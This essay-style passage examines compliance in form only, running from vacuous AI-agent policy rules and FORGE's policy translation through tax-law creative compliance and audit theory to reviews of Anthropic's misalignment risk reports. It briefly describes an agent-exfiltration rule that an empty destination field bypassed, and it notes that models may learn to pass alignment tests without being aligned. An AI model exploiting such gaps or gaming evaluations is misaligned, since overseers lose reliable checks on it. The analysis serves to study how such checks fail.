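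The test at first gives the wrong answer for the billion-dollar limit. Deleting the limit changes the decision on a billion-dollar refund, so the limit counts as having an effect. This happens because Cedar's schema defines an amount only as a number, whereas a chip designer gives the program a model of which runs are possible. The shop can supply the missing fact by adding a rule that forbids refunds above $2,000, its largest order, to both versions of the policy. Both versions then allow exactly the refunds up to $2,000, so the comparison should report them as equivalent, showing that the limit has no effect on any refund the shop could make.

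Vacuity tests are harder to apply to other kinds of check. Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that vacuity detection can take exponentially more computation than model checking for one general class of requirements, but is practical in many useful cases. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds AI agents, notes that most checks in that software are commands and test suites, which have no automatic vacuity test.

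Vacuous passes do occur in agent policies. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule to stop an agent from sending information to an unauthorised destination after it has read untrusted material. The rule checks each destination in the request. If the destination field is empty, there is nothing to check and the request passes. The researchers therefore added a second rule that blocks requests with no destination.

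### From ordinary language to formal rules

Translating a written policy into formal rules can change its meaning while leaving every rule valid. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that refunds are "limited to $500 or less" but enforces this with the condition "amount < 500", which denies a refund of exactly $500. The rule names a real tool, allows some refunds and denies others, so logical analysis should not flag it.

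Palumbo and colleagues distinguish between a translation's coverage and its faithfulness. A translation has full coverage if at least one formal rule represents each relevant requirement in the text, and it is faithful if the requirement behind each rule justifies that rule. A translation that leaves out "refunds need a receipt" fails on coverage, and one that turns "$500 or less" into "below $500" fails on faithfulness. Both tests only compare the rules with the text, so a policy such as "Allow refunds below one billion dollars" can easily pass them even though it restricts almost nothing.

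The FORGE system blocks tool calls that violate rules written in Datalog, a logic language. It splits a policy's text into numbered requirements, and a language model then writes rules labelled with those numbers. A program can check that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement, but a rule with the right number and the wrong content would still pass.

The next step, back-translation, tests the rule's content. A language model receives a rule and its number, but not the original text, and describes in English what the rule does. The system then compares this description with the requirement. Hiding the text matters because a model that had just read "$500 or less" might describe "amount < 500" that way. Without the text, it should correctly write "below $500".

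FORGE also runs the agent without enforcement and records its actions. A language model judges from the written policy whether each action was allowed. The researchers' system then revises the rules until they match those judgments, except where the judgments were clearly wrong.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the whole process on an airline's customer-service policy. They produced five translations and ran each one 15 times across three tasks that hadn't been used in the translation. The agent completed its task in 67 of the 75 runs, compared with all 15 runs under the researchers' handwritten rules. Two of the translations also succeeded in all 15 runs, while the worst succeeded in 10. The experiment is small, and it doesn't separate the effect of back-translation from that of the other steps.

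Seven of the eight failures came from a single task, in which the translated rules blocked a cancellation that the airline's policy allows. The main error was requiring an accepted reason for every cancellation, when the policy requires one only if the customer is relying on travel insurance. Neither back-translation nor comparison with the judge prevented this error. The recorded runs contained three attempted cancellations, and the judge labeled all of them violations, so a rule banning every cancellation would have matched the judge's labels. The translator and the judge were also the same underlying model, so both could misread a requirement in the same way and the comparison would show no disagreement.

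The scores may also hide rules that are too lax, because the tasks are graded mainly on the final state of the airline's or shop's database. Palumbo and colleagues examined runs of a similar retail test without FORGE and found 17 in which the agent violated the policy by looking up products before verifying the customer's identity. Thirteen of these runs received full marks.

In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) directly measured how many errors back-translation finds. A language model converted 714 sentences from public requirements documents, such as those for a health-record system, into access rules. A fixed template turned each rule back into English, and a model judged whether the original sentence stated that rule. Unlike FORGE's back-translator, this judge saw the original sentence.

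The researchers themselves marked 31 of the translations as wrong. The judge and five simpler checks sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the 31. A reviewer would read about 75 sentences instead of 714 and miss five errors. Checks on structure alone are much weaker. They caught 11 of 120 overly broad rules that the team had inserted earlier, such as rules allowing access to a patient's whole record where the sentence allowed only an identifier.

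Even a faithful rule can change meaning when software enforces it. Habib and colleagues' enforcement program can't evaluate conditions such as "after registration closes", so the first version of their policy kept these conditions only as comments. As a result, 98 of its 715 permissions applied at all times. The program still gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, because the researchers had worked out those answers from the compiled rules rather than the original sentences. They recommend a stricter version that leaves out conditional permissions. This version denied 23 of the requests that the first had granted, but also gave the expected answer to all 390.

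## Creative compliance: meeting a rule's wording while defeating its purpose

Similar arrangements to the billion-dollar refund limit have a longer history in tax and company law. Doreen McBarnet, a professor of socio-legal studies, has spent decades interviewing the lawyers, accountants and regulators who deal with them. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001), she uses the term creative compliance for arranging one's affairs to meet a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. The paper draws partly on joint research with Christopher Whelan.

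People who comply creatively look for gaps in the law, exemptions they can fit into, and precise definitions they can stay just outside. Precise definitions are especially useful because people can see exactly what to change. UK employers, for example, had to pay national insurance (a tax on earnings) on salaries but not on shares, so financial firms began paying part of their salaries in shares. The government then extended the charge to any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms switched to fine wine, which wasn't traded on a recognised exchange but which employees could also turn into cash immediately.

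### The orphan subsidiary

A British parent company has to publish accounts for its whole group, so that it can't hide debts or losses in another company it controls. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. McBarnet describes how A could control B without meeting either test:

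1. B issues ordinary shares and preference shares in equal amounts. A buys the ordinary shares and A's bank buys the preference shares, so A owns exactly half of B, not more than half.
2. A and the bank each appoint half of the directors, so A doesn't control the composition of the board.
3. Each of A's directors gets two votes, while each of the bank's directors gets one.

Suppose the board has four directors. A's two directors have four votes and the bank's two have two, so A wins every vote. If B borrows £100 million, the debt doesn't appear in A's group accounts. Well-known British companies routinely used such "orphan subsidiaries" in the 1980s to improve their reported finances, which could raise share prices and managers' pay.

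Each clause of the definition shows how the scheme can avoid it. Owning exactly half avoids "more than half", and changing the votes instead of the directors avoids "composition of the board". A linter's 200-line limit shows just as directly that a file of 199 lines will pass.

Strict enforcement had even helped companies justify leaving orphan subsidiaries out of their group accounts. In 1981, prosecutors won a case against directors who had included a company in their group accounts before fully acquiring it. The directors had argued that they already controlled it in substance. The government then stressed that companies must follow the legal definitions exactly. Companies with orphan subsidiaries later cited the case to argue that the law forbade them to include those subsidiaries.

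### More rules or broader principles

Regulators often respond to such a scheme with a new rule, which gives companies another definition to work around. McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, describes this cycle in banking. An international agreement of 1988 required banks to hold capital in proportion to their risks. Capital that a bank never had to repay, such as equity, counted most toward the requirement. By 1989 some preference shares were permanent in legal form, but their terms allowed the bank to redeem them after five years.

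Companies can also get around a rule by changing how they measure what it covers. US standard-setters tightened their rules on hidden debts after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had kept liabilities out of its accounts. In 2003, researchers at an international bank considered how its industry could avoid the new rules. Their ideal was an "aggressive (but not manifestly unreasonable)" way of measuring each party's share in a venture, with results that would not closely match the risks that party actually bore.

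Rules also multiply when nobody is evading them. Braithwaite (2008), in *Regulatory Capitalism*, describes how this happened with American nursing homes. If an inspector failed one home on a vague standard but passed a similar home, the first would complain of unfairness, and its trade association would ask for more precise wording. Consumer groups wanted this too, because they thought vague standards were unenforceable. Legislators could please both by splitting one standard into two, and later splitting those. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards, and most states had at least as many of their own.

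A broad principle avoids some of these problems. The Companies Act 1989 added a wider definition of a subsidiary, based on whether the parent had a stake in the company and actually exercised control. This definition covered the orphan subsidiary, however its shares were split. Companies responded with the "deadlocked joint venture", in which two companies each owned half of a third and claimed that neither controlled it. The third company's debts then appeared in neither owner's accounts.

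Principles also make it harder to know in advance what is allowed, and they give officials more discretion. Critics object that officials can use it to condemn an arrangement after the event. McBarnet recounts that a British accounting standard requiring companies to report the substance of their transactions took nine years and four drafts. Companies demanded guidance on how it would apply, and some then treated the examples as new rules to work around. Court judgments can also become rules to work around. In one tax case, judges remarked that a circular series of deals had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Designers of later schemes added a business purpose, recorded it in the minutes and spread the deals over a longer period.

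Regulators may also be reluctant to use a principle against companies that can afford to fight them in court. From 1991, a British review panel had the power to reject accounts that followed the detailed rules but failed to give "a true and fair view". Ten years later, it had never done so. McBarnet suggests this was partly because the panel was wary of losing in court.

Decker's review for the British government, *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (2018), found little systematic evidence on which approach works better. Most regulators combine the two. A similar trade-off would arise if an organisation required its agents' refund limits to be "effective". In a shop whose largest order is $2,000, this would rule out both the $10,000 limit and the billion-dollar one. But a reviewer would have to judge each policy, and the policy's author couldn't be sure beforehand whether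 a $1,500 limit would pass.

The evidence from tax and accounting shows how such schemes work and how their designers think, but not what share of companies use them. It also concerns clients who can pay for expert advice. People who write agent policies rarely have a lawyer to help them get past a linter, but they hardly need one to enter a very large number as a limit.

### The author's choice as an inequality

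A simple model compares what the two kinds of fix cost the author. A hollow fix is cheaper when

cost of hollow fix + (chance of detection × penalty) < cost of substantive fix

Suppose the refund policy's author can make a hollow fix, entering a limit of $10,000, in 0.2 hours. A substantive fix takes 6 hours, because the author has to study past refunds, agree on a threshold with the supervisor and write a test. There is a 5% chance that someone discovers the hollow fix, in which case the author would spend 20 hours on repairs and explanations. These figures are illustrative. The expected time for the hollow fix is 0.2 + (0.05 × 20) = 1.2 hours, a fifth of the time for the substantive one.

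At the break-even point, the two fixes cost the same:

0.2 + (chance of detection × 20) = 6

chance of detection = (6 − 0.2) / 20 = 0.29

So the chance of detection would have to rise from 5% to more than 29% before the substantive fix became cheaper.

The result depends heavily on the penalty. If an author who is caught only has to do the 6 hours of work after all, the break-even chance of detection is 5.8 / 6, or about 97%. Creative compliance often brings no penalty beyond this. McBarnet calls it a form of "fraud insurance", because a tax scheme can fail in court without anyone treating it as fraud. A hollow fix offers similar protection, since an honest mistake could have produced the same text.

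Making the substantive fix easier also changes the result. If a tool that lists past refunds by size cut the work from 6 hours to 1, the substantive fix would take less work on average than the hollow one, even if the hollow one had only a 5% chance of being detected.

The chance of detection is hard to estimate. *Off-Balance Sheet Financing* (2017) points out that companies that succeed in concealing debts don't advertise it, so evidence of their success is unavailable. Similarly, a team that has found three fixes that comply only in form can't tell whether there were four in total or sixty.

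The model treats a penalty as a price, as economists who study law have traditionally done. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2008), in *Legal Innovation and the Compliance Paradox*, argue that forces outside the law also affect behaviour and can work against a legal change. Professional pride is one such force, and it may favour the substantive fix. Some authors would be ashamed to put their name to a meaningless limit, even if nobody else noticed. In the original example, an author would choose the substantive fix if they would rather do an extra 4.8 hours of work than feel that shame.

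Honest error doesn't fit the model. An author who copies the $10,000 limit from a template and believes it is suitable hasn't compared the two fixes, so a higher penalty may make no difference. A paper published by the OECD (1993) lists failure of understanding as a source of non-compliance, along with loss of belief in the law and unfair procedures. Deadlines also limit what a penalty can achieve, because an author with one hour left before a release can't do six hours of work.

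*New governance regulation and lawyers* notes that most research on how organisations respond to regulation emphasises resistance and superficial compliance, but it cites evidence that organisations respond substantively under some conditions.

### Precise rules and broad standards in nursing homes

*The Politics of Legalism* (1995) compares nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States. John and Valerie Braithwaite began the study expecting inspectors to apply precise rules more consistently than vague ones. Australia had introduced 31 broad standards in 1987, covering matters such as residents' dignity and a "homelike environment", while American inspectors in most states had to check more than a thousand regulations.

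To test the Australian standards, the researchers placed an experienced nurse in each of 50 homes during an official inspection. The nurse and the government team separately gathered evidence and rated each standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before comparing ratings. Their total scores had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, which rose to 0.96 after they discussed their differences. Even on the "homelike environment" standard, their initial ratings matched in 88% of homes.

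For the United States, the researchers relied on earlier studies in which two teams inspected the same homes:

| Study | Timing of the two inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin project, 20 homes | About a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | A day apart | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | At the same time | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |

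These percentages leave out the regulations that both teams considered met, so they are not directly comparable with the Australian figures. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and each cites 20 for breaches, with five rules cited by both. The teams agree on only 5 of the 35 rules that either cited, or 14%, but they agree on 470 of the 500 rules overall, or 94%. Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that having more rules creates more ways to disagree, that all the studies were small and flawed, and that their conclusion could be wrong.

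However, another result from Wisconsin supports them. When five pairs of professionals rated nine homes on just 11 criteria, the reliability coefficient was 0.78. American professionals could apparently judge homes fairly consistently when they had few criteria to apply. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on this measure barely correlated with the number of official citations (0.12).

The researchers also watched 103 inspections in the two countries and saw how a long list of precise rules could produce inconsistent results. Nobody could remember a thousand regulations. One American inspector said that inspectors used about 10% of them repeatedly, and others forgot some rules entirely. Having more rules also gave inspectors more discretion, because a single problem, such as tying a resident to a chair without good reason, could breach several rules, and they could choose a citation with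 serious consequences or one with almost none. They then marked the remaining rules as met, often without discussing them.

Australian inspection teams could discuss the evidence for each of their 31 standards, and they had to explain their ratings to the home's managers. They also relied heavily on what residents told them, so two inspectors who disagreed about what counts as good food could still agree on whether the residents liked it.

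Consistent ratings can still be wrong. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare them to measurements made with a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which gives the same wrong answer every time. American inspectors systematically checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors did not do this check on their first visit, so they consistently missed such errors.

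### Ritualism

Precise requirements can also lead people to go through the motions. Braithwaite calls this ritualism, a term from the sociologist Robert Merton, and defines it as accepting the approved means to a goal while losing sight of the goal. Unlike creative compliance, ritualism doesn't require a clever scheme or a wish to evade the rule. The accounting scholar Michael Power describes something similar in audits, which he calls "rituals of comfort".

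According to the nursing-home records in one American study, staff were repositioning 95% of the residents at risk of pressure sores every two hours. Researchers who observed the residents found that staff were not moving 78% of them even every three hours. An inspector who read only the records would have thought that nearly all of these residents were getting the care they needed. A developer who copies ticked boxes from the last approved change into a new one, only because the form requires them, is doing much the same thing.

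Ritualism can be overcome. In the late 1980s, American nursing homes regularly tied up 42% of their residents. If an inspector objected, a nurse could produce a doctor's signed order, and the inspector would usually accept it. Campaigners then publicised homes that managed without restraints, and inspectors began to ask whether a restraint was necessary and whether staff had looked for alternatives, instead of just accepting the signed order. By 2006 the figure was below 4%. Braithwaite gives the campaign much of the credit, although new federal regulations in the same period may also have helped.

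### What changes when software does the inspecting

Some of these problems disappear when a program does the checking. A schema check or a line count gives the same result every time it runs on the same file, and it can apply a thousand rules without skipping any. The nursing-home study is therefore no reason to expect inconsistency from such a program. Checks that use a language model are closer to human inspection because they involve judgement.

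A perfectly consistent program can still resemble the 13-inch ruler. Microsoft's verifier, for instance, should pass the empty "PIIScanner" every time.

Consistency also has a drawback, because a program never follows a hunch. Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe a New York trial in which the protocol required inspectors to assess a resident's pressure sore from the medical chart alone. One inspector also watched staff treating the resident and found that the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators counted this as a departure from the protocol, but a program that followed the protocol would have missed the problem.

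Software also makes a test easier to game, because an author can rerun a linter far more often than a nursing home can request an inspection. The author can change a policy one word at a time until it passes, without showing anyone the failed attempts.

Automated checking still leaves room for human discretion, because someone chooses which checks to run, where to set the thresholds and which findings can block a release. A long list of rules may also overwhelm the author instead of the inspector. Decker warns that people subject to too many rules may be unable to keep up with them all. An author facing 300 findings might well look for the quickest way to clear each one, although this is an inference from other fields.

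### Breaking a rule in the name of its purpose

One response to creative compliance could be to let people depart from a rule's wording when they believe they are serving its purpose. In *Creative Non-compliance*, Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2021) studied people who departed from the wording in this way during Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown. They held online discussions and then interviewed 47 of the participants in June and July 2020. Of these, 38 admitted breaking the rules. Many said they had respected the "spirit" of the rules, which they took to be preventing infection.

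One man compared his behaviour to driving at 80 or 90 miles an hour on an empty motorway, which he considered safer than in heavy traffic. A young woman went for a walk with her father before the rules allowed it, but kept two metres away from him. Government advice to use "common sense" encouraged some participants to make such judgements. One said she had followed this advice when she entered a friend's house.

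Meers and colleagues conclude that people can break a rule while remaining committed to its purpose. Their sample was not representative, so the figure of 38 out of 47 doesn't show how common rule-breaking was. They also studied how people justified their behaviour, not whether it was safe. The walk with the father may well have carried little risk, but the people making these judgements wanted the visit or the outing, and if they were wrong, others would bear part of the risk.

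Participants judged others less generously than themselves. The woman who had entered her friend's house thought it fair to criticise other people who "tweak the rules". Many participants were angry with a senior government adviser who had travelled more than 200 miles during the lockdown and claimed to have kept to both the letter and the spirit of the law.

Someone writing an agent policy could make the same kind of argument. Suppose a checker requires a test for the refund limit, and the writer asks for an exemption because a supervisor already reads every large refund request. If that is true, the test may add little. But the writer has an incentive to believe it, because skipping the test saves several hours. Someone else should therefore check with the supervisor.

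## How audits change the organisations they inspect

An auditor checking one rule in one shop can ask the supervisor whether anyone reads the large refund requests. An auditor who covers 200 shops can't watch every supervisor at work, so they will probably ask each shop for a log showing when the supervisor read each request and what the decision was. Each shop then has to keep this log, even if it doesn't help the supervisor.

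In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power studied what such demands do to organisations. The book is mainly about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government.

### Auditing the controls instead of the work

Power argues that auditors need the work to leave traces they can inspect, because they usually arrive after the event, have little time, and often know less about the work than the people they audit. An accountant can't judge whether a surgeon operated well, but can check whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing operations, whether the reviews took place on schedule and whether somebody signed them.

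Most work doesn't by itself leave records an auditor can check, so organisations create them. They write procedures, set measurable targets, name a responsible person and file the evidence. This takes time, and whoever decides what to record also decides which parts of the work an auditor will see.

The auditor then tests the records and the procedures behind them, and certifies the organisation's system of control. Readers can easily mistake the certificate for a judgement on the work itself. Suppose an auditor finds that a shop's refund policy has an owner, the log is complete and a manager signs a review every quarter. The auditor reports that the shop has adequate controls over refunds. A director may then conclude that the agent pays the right customers, although the auditor never examined a refund.

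Power described two ways an audit can fail. In one, which he called decoupling, the organisation keeps the audit separate from its practice. A compliance officer at the shop maintains the policy file, updates the review date and answers the auditor's questions. The developers who run the agent never open the file. After customers complained about delays, the developers raised the escalation threshold in the system prompt from $500 to $1,500. The audit still goes well every year, although the file lists the old threshold.

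An audit can also reshape practice around what auditors can inspect, which Power called colonisation. Suppose the auditor counts how many escalated refunds the supervisor closes within an hour. The supervisor stops phoning customers, because a call takes 20 minutes and the auditor doesn't count calls. The developers delete an instruction to pass on any request that looks odd, because they can't prove to an auditor that the agent follows it. The shop now follows its written policy more closely but catches fewer bad refunds.

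Decoupling is easier to find than colonisation, because anyone who compares the file with the system prompt will see that they contradict each other. In a colonised organisation, the policy, the log and the supervisor's behaviour all agree.

### Policies that nobody carries out and policies that don't work

Power's theory does not explain why an organisation would keep records that do nothing for its work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had offered an explanation in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, which argued that organisations adopt many departments, job titles and procedures because other people regard these as signs of a properly run organisation. This formal structure brings legitimacy, meaning acceptance by regulators, funders and customers, which helps an organisation survive even if the structure makes it no more efficient. When the structure gets in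 the way of the work, organisations keep it but let the work depart from it, and they avoid looking too closely at the results.

A shop might write its refund policy because an online marketplace accepts only sellers that have an AI policy with a named owner. Once the marketplace has accepted the shop, the shop has no further need for the "owner" field. This doesn't require dishonesty. The manager may sincerely believe that responsible companies have such policies, but never have thought about what the owner is supposed to do.

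Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell refined this account in a 2012 article, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. They distinguished between policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, and means–ends decoupling, in which it carries out the policy but the policy does little to achieve its goal. They argued that means–ends decoupling was becoming more common because outsiders were checking more often whether organisations did what they promised, which made it riskier to ignore a policy but not to carry out an ineffective one.

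The refund policy can suffer from either:

| What happens at the shop | Type of decoupling | Result of comparing the policy with practice |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $500 go to an inbox that nobody reads | Policy–practice | Breach |
| The supervisor studies every refund above $500, but the shop loses its money on repeated claims of $190 | Means–ends | Full compliance |
| The policy escalates refunds above $10,000, and the largest order is $2,000 | Means–ends | Full compliance |

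Monitoring the agent wouldn't expose the $10,000 threshold, because the agent obeys it perfectly. The supervisor in the second row works carefully, so the failure is harder to see than an unread inbox.

The EU's AI Act requires AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks. Watermarking, which hides such a mark in the content, may be a case of means–ends decoupling. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested four systems from Google and Meta on five samples each. For text and audio, they detected the mark in 9 of 10 original samples but only 1 of 20 samples edited in ordinary ways, such as paraphrasing the text or changing the playback speed. For images and video, they detected it in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 edited samples.

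A company that marks all its text would therefore be following the policy, but a reader of a paraphrased copy probably couldn't tell where it came from. The samples are few, and the researchers tested text with a freely available Google model because they couldn't get detection scores from Gemini, Google's commercial one. The good results for images and video also show that the policy can work. Nemecek and colleagues blame the lack of an agreed standard for how much editing a watermark must survive, which lets a company install a weak one and still claim to comply.

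### Compliance programmes that earn legal credit

American law gives companies a financial reason to adopt formal structures. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) explains that courts and regulators in many fields reduce or remove a company's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance programme. Such a programme typically includes a code of conduct, staff training and a way to report misconduct. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, failing to prevent an offence doesn't by itself prove that a programme was ineffective. This is reasonable, since no programme can prevent every offence, but it means that courts have to look for other signs of effectiveness.

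A test based on those signs can come close to checking only that policies and procedures exist. Under two 1998 Supreme Court decisions, an employer can sometimes avoid liability for harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. The Supreme Court never held that a written policy was enough. But one court ruled for a Tennessee state agency because the agency had a policy, a complaint procedure that the employee hadn't used and a two-hour training session. In another case, an employee had complained informally to three managers, but the court held that the employer didn't know about the harassment, because its policy named other people to complain to. However, Krawiec notes that many courts rejected such programmes as proof of good faith when employers tried to avoid punitive damages.

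Giving credit for the programmes would make sense if they worked. Krawiec found only three large studies that tested whether the kind of programme recommended by the sentencing guidelines deters lawbreaking, and none of them supported the idea. In one, M. Cash Mathews compared the codes of conduct of 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980, and found little relationship. Companies whose codes mentioned protecting the corporation's reputation had more violations than others. Mathews's data predate the sentencing guidelines, so they can't show what companies do to earn credit under the guidelines.

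In the most recent of the three studies, Marie McKendall and colleagues measured how closely companies' programmes matched the guidelines' recommendations and compared this with their violations of workplace safety law. The programmes made no difference to violations overall, but companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeated violations, the kind managers are most likely to know about. McKendall and colleagues suspected that some companies were using the programmes as window dressing.

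Krawiec mentions that legal settlements often require companies to adopt a compliance programme, so a bad record may lead to a programme rather than result from one. The studies give no reason to believe that the programmes deter misconduct, but they don't prove that companies adopt them to cover it up.

The evidence on ethics codes is similar. More than 90% of the 500 largest American corporations reported having a code. Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies and concluded that codes changed behaviour only "on very rare occasions". Some had never consulted theirs. This evidence also has a weakness, because employees might not remember, or even notice, a temptation their code helped them resist.

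Krawiec assumes that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations, and she doesn't argue that compliance programmes are always useless, but she objects to the legal credit companies get for having them. A court can easily see that a company has a code of conduct and a training schedule, but it can't easily tell whether they work. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore copy the visible parts and get the same protection as an honest one. The honest company also loses, because it has to pay for the visible parts even if its existing methods work well.

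An agent-policy checker that accepts any text as an owner creates both problems, though the stakes are far lower than in a lawsuit. A careless team gets a clean report by typing "Operations" in the owner field, while a team whose supervisor already handles refunds well still has to spend time filling it in.

### Objections to Power's theory

Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses three weaknesses that critics had found in his 1997 book. The book concentrated on the United Kingdom, didn't explain what keeps audits going, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the outcome that the theory predicts.

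Studying only organisations that an audit has damaged can show how the damage happens, but not how often. Suppose that 100 organisations introduce an audit, and that it damages the work of 10, helps 40 and changes nothing in the other 50. A researcher who visits only the 10 will hear much the same story in each and may conclude that audits damage organisations.

Matuzović's website and McBarnet's tax schemes have the same limitation as evidence about hollow fixes.

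Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that producing an audit trail makes people disposed to produce more. This would explain why a doubtful practice persists and grows despite widespread criticism, whereas legitimacy can explain only why an organisation adopts it. For example, a supervisor who has logged every refund decision for a year may come to feel that a decision isn't finished until it is logged, and will train the next supervisor to work the same way without an auditor having to insist on it.

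This mechanism doesn't have to be harmful, and Power concludes that auditing "may be value-enhancing". The log that discouraged the supervisor from phoning customers could also improve the supervisor's work by showing that one customer has claimed five refunds in a month, which nobody would notice by reading the requests one at a time. The model is theoretical, so it contains no estimate of how often this happens.

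Digital records may also change the argument's starting point. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) asks whether the theory needs adjusting now that the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring. For example, software can record every tool call by a refund agent, so an auditor could examine all the refunds instead of certifying the controls around them. The auditor would still need to know which refunds were correct, and some records would remain poor evidence, such as an "approved" field that the agent fills in itself.

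### What developers thought of the EU AI Act

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), a study at a German university, offers a rare look at how software developers respond to formal requirements for AI. The researchers worked with a start-up that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. The company was already certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But before the study, its governance existed mainly in documents that the developers rarely used and in the knowledge of its AI governance officer, Jarvers. The certificate covered the company's management system and hadn't made the developers aware of what the EU AI Act would require of their product.

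The researchers extracted 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025, seven developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes discussing how to meet them, then charted each by its likely impact and the effort required.

Technical documentation was in the chart's high-effort, low-impact corner, labelled "Money Pit". The developers told the researchers that its value apart from compliance was "negligible". They thought it might help new colleagues or customers, but not enough to justify writing and updating it. Formal risk management was in the same corner. The developers already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, and they thought the formal process would help auditors more than it helped them.

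The developers responded very differently to the requirement to keep logs, because they already wanted a better way to investigate errors that customers reported. They installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records what an AI system does at each step. One engineer said that they had previously depended on customers' incomplete descriptions, but "now we can trace exactly what happened." The records also help meet the Act's logging requirement. Another requirement was to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. The team found that the product's existing labels and messages were enough, so they only had to document them.

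Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers take a requirement seriously when they can see how it helps users or their own work, but may treat it as box-ticking when it seems to help only auditors. If this is right, an attestation checkbox in a pull request is more likely to produce compliance in form only than a test that also helps developers debug the refund agent.

The study is too small to establish the rule. It covers eight people at one company, who spoke in front of the colleague responsible for governance, although an outside researcher helped run the workshop. The company was preparing early by choice, since its current products don't fall into the Act's high-risk categories. The developers gave opinions about documentation, but nobody compared the quality of documents written with and without enthusiasm. The team still planned to draw diagrams of its software's architecture,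 and these could be accurate and useful.

It is also unclear whether better attitudes last. After the workshop, one participant saw governance "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight agreed that it competed with product quality for time and resources. The logging tool shows that a formal requirement can quickly become useful in practice when the developers already wanted something similar. The researchers followed the work for eight weeks, which is too short to tell whether an unwanted requirement, such as technical documentation, becomes useful after a few years.

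### Publishing a safety framework and defending an argument

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. This goes further than a presence check, because a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law. In Bromley and Powell's terms, the law targets policy–practice decoupling. It does less about means–ends decoupling, because it lists the subjects a framework must cover but largely lets developers decide how strict to be.

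A developer that is liable for breaking its promises also has a reason to promise less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a "frontier compliance framework" in addition to its older, voluntary safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the framework is weaker than the voluntary policy and contains nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, because a rigid promise can have bad results in a situation nobody foresaw. But an official who checks only that the framework exists and that the company follows it does not have to decide whether Calvin or Amodei is right.

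Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the part on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe, undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely" to affect all of a model's behaviour. Four narrower claims support it, including one about Anthropic's experience with earlier models. The report also has sections on its methods and limitations. A program that checked for required headings would find many of them in the report, but it couldn't determine whether the four narrower claims justify "very unlikely".

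METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to judge the argument itself. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

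If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, the same safeguards may not be enough for a more capable model next year. A pass-or-fail check would have recorded a pass and left out this warning.

METR assessed Anthropic's February report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

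These reviews also have weaknesses. Jurkovic and colleagues describe theirs as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR couldn't meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. The published criticisms show that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but not that it could make the company change anything.

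Reviewers of AI risk also lack the agreed methods that accountants have. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" AI safety is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. A substantive review therefore depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement.

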